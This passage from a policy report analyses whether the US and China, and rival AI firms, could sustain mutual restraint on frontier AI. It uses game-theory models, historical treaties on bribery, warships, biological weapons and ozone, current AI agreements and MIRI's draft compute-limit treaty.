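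Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain here, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If a firm can build an AI model internally for some time before its rival finds out, it can gain a lead that the rival cannot quickly erase. In the middle range, with a suitable ceiling on the risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that an embedded evaluator could shorten it. The results differ because firms in this model can speed up in response to a rival, so the prospect of early discovery deters each firm from speeding up first.

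*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop permanently, each suspecting that its rival may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while at intermediate levels of trust the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can initially make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. A treaty that required both firms to stop on the same date would reduce this temptation, provided each could quickly confirm that the other had complied.

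### Is restraint rational for the United States and China?

In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they added that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing and deploying frontier AI. In an assurance game, these two claims depend on each other, because restraint is rational for a country only if it expects restraint from the other. Wagman (2026) made this condition explicit in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that each side needs enough confidence that the other is constrained. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint would still be better for both countries, but confidence in the other's restraint would not be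 enough to produce it.

Opponents think the payoffs are different. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure. But this measure leaves out losses from an AI disaster, which the paper treats as a more distant danger than defeat. A government that counted both dangers in the same measure could reach a different conclusion.

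An article for the Lowy Institute accepts that racing could end in catastrophe, but argues that states will race anyway because they see "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty" as worse. This is a good reason to race against a rival who is racing, but not in itself a reason to race against one who is restrained. Suppose fear of defeat lowers the value of being restrained alone in the assurance game from 0 to −7. Country A would then need to be 90 percent sure that B would hold back, up from 67 percent, before it held back too, but it would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, even after allowing for the danger of catastrophe.

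Whether it is worth more depends on how bad a disaster would be and how much the winner would gain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put both into a model of two states choosing whether to race or pause development of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which would harm both. The authors measured the cost of that loss against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

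| Assumption | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Winner gains less (0.7 instead of 1) | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Winner takes all, and capability decides the race more reliably | 1.59 | 8.86 |

Below the number in the middle column, both states race. Between the two numbers, they are in an assurance game. A government that thinks losing control would be about half as bad as a safe win would be good would race if it believed the winner takes all, but would be open to a mutual pause if it believed the winner gains somewhat less. The model is only a rough guide to a ban, because a state that "pauses" in the model can still win the race. Some of its authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

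The size of the existing lead matters too. If one state in the winner-takes-all case has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the other does. The laggard joins it only if the harm from losing control would exceed 2.10, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. So in this model the state that is behind is harder to persuade. Writing about the politics, Salib (2026) similarly concluded in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use a threat to encourage a mutual deal.

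An article in Lawfare argued that a truce makes more sense the more closely matched the rivals are, since it would preserve the balance of power. The thresholds partly support this, as 0.76 is much easier to reach than 2.10. But closely matched rivals are also the most tempted to sprint if they think a disaster would be tolerable, because each can hope to win.

How long a lead lasts may matter as much as its size. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a decisive victory. Lawfare has published the opposing view, that AI capabilities will spread quickly and a temporary lead will bring "only minimal rewards". If so, racing is worth less and a rival's promise is worth more. AI that speeds up AI research could weaken this argument by letting a leader extend its lead faster than others can copy its advances.

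Other critics doubt that the rival will restrain itself. Roussel and colleagues recount that a writer for the American Enterprise Institute answered calls for a ban by pointing to Alibaba's plans to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Those plans are evidence of what Chinese firms do without an agreement, but weaker evidence of how likely China would be to keep one, which is the probability that matters in an assurance game.

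Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), agree that the superpowers face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. But they also argue that if a state's survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs. If they are right, even a binding treaty would do little in a true prisoner's dilemma over survival. It could still work in an assurance game, by changing what each side expects the other to do. Penalties would work better against smaller temptations, such as a few months' lead that rivals could soon erase.

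### More rivals, and races inside one country

Each promise has to be more reliable when there are more rivals. Suppose that in the assurance game one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone else, and that each rival independently keeps its word with the same probability. That probability has to be at least 67 percent with one rival, 82 percent with two, and 92 percent with five. A treaty could ease the problem by taking effect only once all the important rivals had joined, but then any one of them could block it.

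Restraint can still be possible with more than two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh noted that their upper limit on how far the race goes still holds if stopping is immediately visible and everyone is known to be rational. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and stop in turn, down to the last firm, which prefers to stop once the others have. This could fail if any firm hides its work or does not care about the danger.

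Ferguson (2026) observed that frontier AI involves two races at once, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. They found that when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers and commitment devices can help, but only under some conditions.

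Firms in one country, unlike states, have a government above them that can change their payoffs. If American firms were in the prisoner's dilemma described above, Congress could set a fine that made the expected penalty greater than 1, and no firm would have to trust another. Firms that would all earn more by racing might oppose such a law, but they would have to obey it.

However, the government may refuse to pass the law if it fears handing the lead to another country, so a race between states can keep a race between firms going. Domestic pressure can also keep the race between states going, because firms or voters may block an agreement that would benefit their country, as in Putnam's two-table game. Roussel and colleagues pointed out that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, while a real US administration also has to win elections every four years.

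## Did earlier treaties hold when the parties were rivals?

The treaty against foreign bribery is the closest precedent for using a treaty to resist competitive pressure. An official seeking a bribe can point out that another bidder will pay, so a company that refuses may lose the contract. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe officials abroad. Twenty years later a treaty extended the rule to most of their rivals, and researchers have since measured how bribery changed among companies that were covered and companies that were not. Treaties on warships, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals also bound rivals, but the evidence about them is mostly historical.

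### From one country's law to a treaty

*Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) describes the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act as the first law to make bribing foreign officials a domestic crime. American companies complained that it put them at a disadvantage, and for two decades the authorities brought few cases. In 1988 the United States amended the law to require the president to negotiate with other members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. This led to the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which took effect in 1999. Its original signatories accounted for 64 percent of world exports and 85 percent of overseas direct investment.

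The Convention binds governments, and each government must punish its own companies. No court can make it do so. Instead, the members review one another and publish reports that the country under review cannot block. The first two rounds of review dealt mainly with whether countries had passed suitable laws. The third, which began in 2010, looked at whether they enforced them. Reviewers criticised Australia, for instance, because 28 referrals to its police had led to only one prosecution. Drago Kos, who chaired the group running the reviews, admitted that "we cannot literally force them to do anything". Still, *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) counts 641 foreign bribery cases brought by signatories between 2010 and 2014, up from 259 in the previous five years.

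### Bribery in Vietnam

Jensen and Malesky used annual surveys of foreign investors in Vietnam to find out whether companies also bribed less. Japan and South Korea, two of the largest sources of investment there, had signed the Convention, while Taiwan and Singapore had not.

Asking companies directly about bribery would have been misleading. After the third round began, the share of companies from signatory countries that refused to answer a direct question about it rose from about 26 to 33 percent, so a fall in admitted bribery might only have shown that companies were more afraid to admit it. The survey therefore included a list experiment. A random half of the companies saw a list of three harmless things a company might do to register in Vietnam, such as hiring a local law firm, and the other half saw the same list plus an informal payment to speed things up. Each company gave only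 the number of things it had done, so none had to admit to bribery. The average was 1.882 for the longer list and 1.629 for the shorter one, which implies that about 25 percent of companies had paid a bribe.

Among companies that registered before the third round, 30 percent of those from signatory countries had paid bribes, compared with 21 percent of the rest. Among those that registered later, the figures were 22 and 27 percent. After adjusting for industry, survey year and type of company, Jensen and Malesky estimated that the third round reduced the share of companies from signatory countries that paid bribes by 19.3 percentage points relative to the others.

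Most of that difference came from a rise of 14.4 points among companies from countries outside the Convention. Bribery fell by about 8 points among companies whose home governments had investigated or punished someone for bribing abroad, and hardly changed among companies whose governments had not. Britain passed a tougher law in 2010, largely because of its commitments under the Convention, and British companies' bribery rate then fell from 45 to 24 percent. This suggests that signing the treaty did little to reduce bribery unless a government also enforced it at home.

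The 19.3-point estimate assumes that signatory companies would have followed the same upward trend as their rivals without the Convention. If the Convention caused part of the rivals' increase, the estimate is too high, and the 8-point fall in the raw figures may be a better estimate. Jensen and Malesky also found no robust evidence that kickbacks on government contracts fell, partly because the survey could not show whether those payments were made before or after 2010.

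### The companies outside the Convention

The rise in bribery among companies from non-signatory countries was unexpected. Jensen and Malesky suggested that bribery might be increasing across Vietnam, that officials might be demanding more from these companies to make up for lost income, or that the Convention might have driven away their competitors.

*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) turns the last explanation into a formal model. In the model, companies can stay out of a market, enter it honestly, or pay a bribe that guarantees access. The more companies enter, the less each one earns. A treaty makes bribery riskier for the companies it covers, so fewer of them enter. This raises the profits available to companies outside the treaty and gives them more reason to bribe. A company covered by the treaty can also hire a subcontractor that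 isn't covered to pay the bribe.

The Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* tested the model on eight annual surveys from 2010 to 2017, each covering more than 1,500 investors in Vietnam. After the third round began, the share of new investors from countries that enforced the Convention fell, and their companies were more likely to hide bribes through local subcontractors.

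According to the Duke summary, bribery by companies from countries outside the Convention rose enough to offset the reduction among companies from signatory countries. The raw figures suggest that the offset was only partial. Signatory countries supplied 59 percent of the investors in the survey. If that share had been constant, the overall bribery rate would have fallen from about 26 to 24 percent. For a full offset, companies from non-signatory countries would also have had to take a larger share of the market.

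Crippa and colleagues looked for the same effect worldwide, using 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. They counted only the 658 that first came to light outside the company's home country, because otherwise companies would have looked more corrupt if their own governments investigated them more thoroughly. They compared markets where companies under the third round faced little competition from outsiders with markets where they faced a lot. The table gives the changes as percentages of the average number of cases for a pair of countries not under the third round.

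| Competition from companies outside | Growth in the gap between the two groups | Attributed to less bribery by companies inside | Attributed to more bribery by companies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 143% | 100% | 43% |
| High | 286% | 100% | 186% |

In the most competitive markets, companies outside the Convention added nearly two bribery cases for every one it prevented. But the split in the last two columns assumes that the Convention reduced bribery by the same amount in every market. If companies under the Convention cut back more where competition was fiercest, Crippa and colleagues have counted some of that reduction as leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to those a treaty does not bind. The direction of the result still fits the worked example, in which an AI firm could lose its customer to an unbound rival.

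The Convention also shows how a government can yield to competitive pressure without leaving a treaty. On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered prosecutors to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. In the order, quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, he argued that overuse of the law harmed "American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". In June the Justice Department announced that it would resume enforcement, focusing on cases that protect American companies, according to The Race to the Bottom's *A New Day for Foreign Bribery Cases* (2025). About six months after the order, the National Law Review (2025) found that the department had started no new cases that year.

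Critics thought the pause would leave American companies more exposed to pressure. The International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* describes a letter to the attorney general in which the official who had overseen the drafting of the Convention, along with Kos and others, warned that foreign officials would probably ask American companies for bribes more often if enforcement stayed weak. Schelling made the same argument about the clerk who cannot open the vault, whom robbers have less reason to threaten because he cannot comply.

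### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of rival naval powers. The United States, Britain and Japan were each building battleships they could hardly afford. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain up to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building capital ships for ten years.

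Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew its delegates had permission to settle for that. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, believed an unlimited race against a much richer country would leave Japan further behind than the treaty would. Unlike the weaker state in Roussel and colleagues' model, Japan could not hope to win by cutting corners, since money and shipyards largely decided the race in battleships.

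The treaty had no inspectors. Governments had to tell each other the dimensions of each new ship and when they started building it, and they relied on naval attachés and spies to check. This worked fairly well for battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that are hard to hide. Limits on smaller ships were easier to evade, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded their official weight.

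A bigger problem was that the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. The navies therefore competed to build cruisers of the maximum size. Talks in Geneva to stop this failed in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those totals.

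In Japan, the new limits provoked the kind of pressure that a treaty is supposed to withstand. The naval staff told the government that the ratio endangered the country. Prime Minister Hamaguchi ratified the London treaty anyway, and a nationalist shot him a few weeks later. Opponents of the limits then gained control of the navy, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty.

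The exit rules slowed Japan down. No party could leave before the end of 1936, and leaving required two years' notice but no reason (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Japan used the time to design the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size, and began building it in 1937. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice, so its rivals had time to respond.

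The battleship limits were a success, lasting almost 15 years between countries that later went to war. But the United States may have given up fewer ships than the treaty cancelled, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for them. The treaty also lasted only as long as Japan's leaders accepted an inferior position. This gives some support to Salib's argument that China would not accept permanent inferiority in AI, although Japan accepted inferiority for more than a decade.

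### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Countries may still work with dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether a laboratory is violating the ban depends largely on the purpose of its work. The Convention has no inspection body. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

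The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme remained officially secret until President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

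Fear of American cheating seems to have been part of the motive for the Soviet biological weapons programme, or at least part of the justification. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans had a secret programme too. He changed his mind in 1991, after joining a delegation that visited former American weapons sites and found nothing in use. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. If Soviet leaders shared Alibek's belief, the two countries may have been in something like the assurance game, and proof that the Americans had stopped might have been enough to persuade the Soviets to stop too. If the leaders simply wanted the weapons, reassurance would not have changed their minds, though inspections could still have exposed the programme.

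Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. American and Chinese AI companies would probably have similar objections to letting a rival's inspectors see their work.

Finke counted 189 parties to the Convention and reports that no country has ever left it. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States. Membership is weak evidence that such a treaty is working, since a country that can cheat without much risk has no reason to leave.

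### Trade limits and the ozone layer

Countries have had more success limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members mainly to research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later agreements required a complete phase-out. Developing countries had extra time and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

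The Montreal Protocol addressed leakage, the shift of production to countries outside the treaty, by restricting trade. Its members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. A country that stayed out to win business would therefore lose its largest customers, and one that only used CFCs would lose its suppliers. As more countries joined, those outside lost more trade. The Protocol also took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not have to bear the cost alone.

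Industry first resisted controls and then helped spread them. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers feared further national rules that their European competitors would escape. In 1986 their trade association endorsed international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, thought it could develop substitutes within several years if regulation created a market for them. It had more to gain from a worldwide rule than from an American rule or a voluntary promise to stop selling a profitable product.

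Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production and trade of ozone-depleting substances each year, and scientists can check the reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

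The Protocol also has an unusual rule for changing its limits. If members try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions can tighten the controls on a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member. A country can reject only the addition of a new chemical, as it could reject an amendment to most treaties.

Finke notes that no country has left either ozone treaty. But the members faced weaker temptations than the naval powers did. The US government's analysis found that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, because it would prevent skin cancers. A country in that position can act without a rival's promise, although it still gains when others join.

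### Do treaties restrain states or attract restrained ones?

Countries keep most of their treaties most of the time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this may only show that countries rarely promise anything difficult. The paper measures a treaty's depth by how far it moves countries from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more tempted countries are to break it, and the stronger the penalties it needs. A shallow AI treaty, such as one that capped training runs at ten times the largest size anyone was planning, would have perfect compliance but no effect.

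A related difficulty is that countries choose which treaties to join. Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday transactions. Governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for differences in their economies. Von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that governments may accept the rule because they already intend to follow it. She used a statistical method that also allowed for unobserved reasons for joining, and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect. In response, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) compared countries that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and again found that accepting it had an effect.

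In an assurance game, a treaty can help even if it never changes its signers' behaviour. If only governments that intend to hold back will sign, a nervous rival can treat a signature as evidence of that intention. However, this works only if governments that plan to cheat have a reason not to sign. The Soviet Union, for example, had little to lose by signing the ban on biological weapons, because nobody could check whether it complied.

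The anti-bribery research partly avoids the selection problem. Taiwan has great difficulty joining international organisations because of its dispute with China, so its absence from the Convention is weak evidence of how its companies feel about bribery. When Jensen and Malesky compared only Japanese and South Korean companies with Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, they still found a relative reduction of 21 percentage points. They also measured the effect from the start of the third round, years after most governments had signed, which makes it less likely that the decision to sign explains the result. Crippa and colleagues compared countries that had entered the third round with signatories still waiting for it, and found similar results, but had too little data to be conclusive.

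In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

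An average across hundreds of studies is a rough guide to how a treaty between two superpowers would work, and few such treaties have existed. Governments may also accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Still, the finding agrees with the evidence that companies reduced bribery only if their own government was prepared to punish them.

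### What carries over to frontier AI

It is easier to measure computing power than to establish what a laboratory is for. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the view that computing power can be detected, quantified and withheld by suppliers because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. A limit on training computation would resemble the limit on a warship's tonnage and could fail in a similar way, because AI developers keep getting more capability out of each FLOP, much as naval designers fitted more fighting power into 10,000 tons.

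The limit would therefore need frequent changes. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review it every year and another to revise it as often as "every couple of months". Changing it under the Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be quicker than passing an amendment that each country has to ratify. But a government that believes its security depends on the limit may refuse to join a treaty that lets other countries outvote it.

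Frontier AI has few producers, which should help, because a treaty could cover most of it with a handful of countries. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol cut off trade in CFCs with non-members. This threat would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

Leakage would probably depend on whether the treaty limited training or deployment. Very few companies can train a frontier model, so a training limit might hold for some time before outsiders caught up. Customers who dislike a deployment limit can switch immediately to an existing model from a country outside the treaty. This makes deployment limits more like the anti-bribery rules, since any company can pay a bribe. Those rules leaked most where competition was strongest.

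Speed is the greatest difference from the earlier cases. Two years' notice was useful when a battleship took four years to build. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at about seven months. He also contrasts AI's exponential pace with the slow, roughly steady loss of ozone. Governments could begin with a research treaty in 1985 and agree on cuts later, but Finke argues that an AI agreement should impose limits from the start and decide later when to relax them.

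Frontier AI is also worth much more to civilians than anything these treaties restricted. Navies saved money by building fewer battleships, and the makers of CFCs could sell substitutes. An AI company that gives up a larger model loses potential revenue, and its customers may lose advances in medicine or software. The same model may help with both vaccine research and cyberattacks, so a ban on dangerous purposes alone would be hard to verify, a problem the Biological Weapons Convention never solved. A ban on large training runs would be easier to check but would also stop some harmless and valuable ones.

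## What have states agreed on frontier AI, and what has been proposed?

No treaty limits the training of frontier AI. The first treaty devoted to AI has not taken effect, and the United States and China have agreed on little more than further talks. Researchers have proposed much stronger commitments, and the most detailed draft would ban even some new training runs that are smaller than those that produced many models already in use.

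Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, graded international agreements on three measures. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its members. Precision is how exactly its rules define what members must do. Delegation is how far members let a third party, such as a court, interpret and apply the rules. The paper rated arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union as binding and precise but low on delegation, so rivals can accept serious limits without letting a third party interpret and apply them.

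A vague rule gives a minister under pressure little help, even if it is binding, because a general can argue that almost any project complies with it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires each party to ensure that the development and use of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.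 The EU will apply the principles to companies through its existing AI law.

Three exemptions leave most of the pressures on frontier AI outside the Convention. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these should still comply with international law. The Convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore let a company train a model of any size without breaching the treaty.

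*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticised the Convention's security exemption as a blanket one and warned that unclear duties for private companies could jeopardise the Convention's aims. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the Convention's principles and obligations were so broad and heavily qualified that they raised "serious questions about their legal certainty and effective enforceability".

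The Convention also delegates little authority to international bodies. Each party reports to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and sets up independent oversight at home. If two parties disagree about what the Convention requires, they negotiate or choose another peaceful method, so neither can take the other to court without its agreement.

The Convention does not bind anyone yet. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member countries of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The EU is not a member country, so at least four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member countries. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified. China has not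 signed, and it could join only after the Convention takes effect and if every party agreed to invite it.

If the Convention took effect, it could help a welfare ministry refuse an unaccountable system for judging benefit claims, even if neighbouring governments were saving money by using one. It would not help a firm resist the US Department of War's "any lawful use" clause, or a government resist a call to train larger models than China's.

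### Declarations and talks

At the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Neither the declaration nor any later summit set a limit on such models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments sought agreement among the companies that build the models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined.

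The Carnegie Endowment judged in early 2025 that coordination between the United States and China on frontier AI had "lacked traction", except for an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no inspectors, but its meaning is fairly clear. A president could cite it to refuse a demand to automate nuclear launches in case the other side does so first, but it doesn't apply to any other demand.

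In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Three months later Xi visited Washington, and he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue is about the technology's risks and benefits, and its next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, but this is one government's account of what both agreed, and Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

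A channel like this could be useful in an assurance game, where each country races mainly because it is unsure what the other will do. For example, if a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American network, Chinese officials could explain the accident before the Americans treated it as an attack. But neither government promised to forgo any model or training run, so neither gained a new reason to refuse demands to move faster.

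Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identified a practical obstacle to a stronger deal. In both countries, the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, and officials who have that authority lack the expertise. Neither government has an institution that combines the two and could deliver results enforceable in both countries.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human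 control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Schelling's warning about commitments that the other side cannot see applies here. If a general who wants faster automated targeting questions what "involvement" means, a minister has no text to consult for an answer.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draw up international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that the conference left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Binding rules could help a defence ministry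 hold back from fielding such a weapon even when a rival has fielded one. They would restrict only one use of AI, so developers could still train whatever models they liked.

The table applies the three measures to all these arrangements. The grades are judgements based on what the governments have made public.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | High for a country that ratifies, once in force | Low | Low |
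| Summit declarations, 2023–2025 | Low | Low | None |
| Biden–Xi agreement on nuclear weapons | Low | Moderate | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Low | Low | None |
| Shenzhen talks | Low | Low | None |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | Undecided | No rules drafted yet | Undecided |

The only arrangement with a high grade for obligation is the one that exempts defence and unreleased models.

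### A draft treaty to stop the race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has long warned that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. In 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

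The main rule is a limit on the computation used in training. Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would be banned from training above that. MIRI's *Summary* adds a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training after a model's main run.

These limits are low. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would come just under the upper limit, by the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The trillion-parameter example used earlier would use 120 times that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would prohibit training it again. People could keep using it, as they could other existing models.

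Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some of these thresholds only trigger oversight, and some proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models that companies could not.

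To make the limit enforceable, the draft requires the parties to find existing AI chips, track new ones, and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would need less than three weeks, which helps explain why the draft would also restrict research on training a model across many sites.

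The research limits go further and would cover more efficient AI chips, new ways to make them, and methods that either make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduce the computation they need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Eventually ordinary computers might be enough, so a cap on computation alone would stop working. Research on narrow systems, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, could continue.

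### Who would run it, and what happens to outsiders

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous consent, with the United States and China as its first and possibly only members. A technical body would track chips, inspect facilities and update the thresholds, but either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change a key threshold for up to 30 days without the council's approval. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run.

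Scher and colleagues wanted few governments on the council so that it could respond quickly. The two vetoes would protect a government under pressure at home, since a US president could not grant a general's request for a higher limit without China's consent. The protection would be weaker if both governments came under pressure at once, because they could loosen the rules together without anyone else's consent. A larger council would offer more protection, much as Schelling's many bets did, but it would be slower to lower the threshold when necessary.

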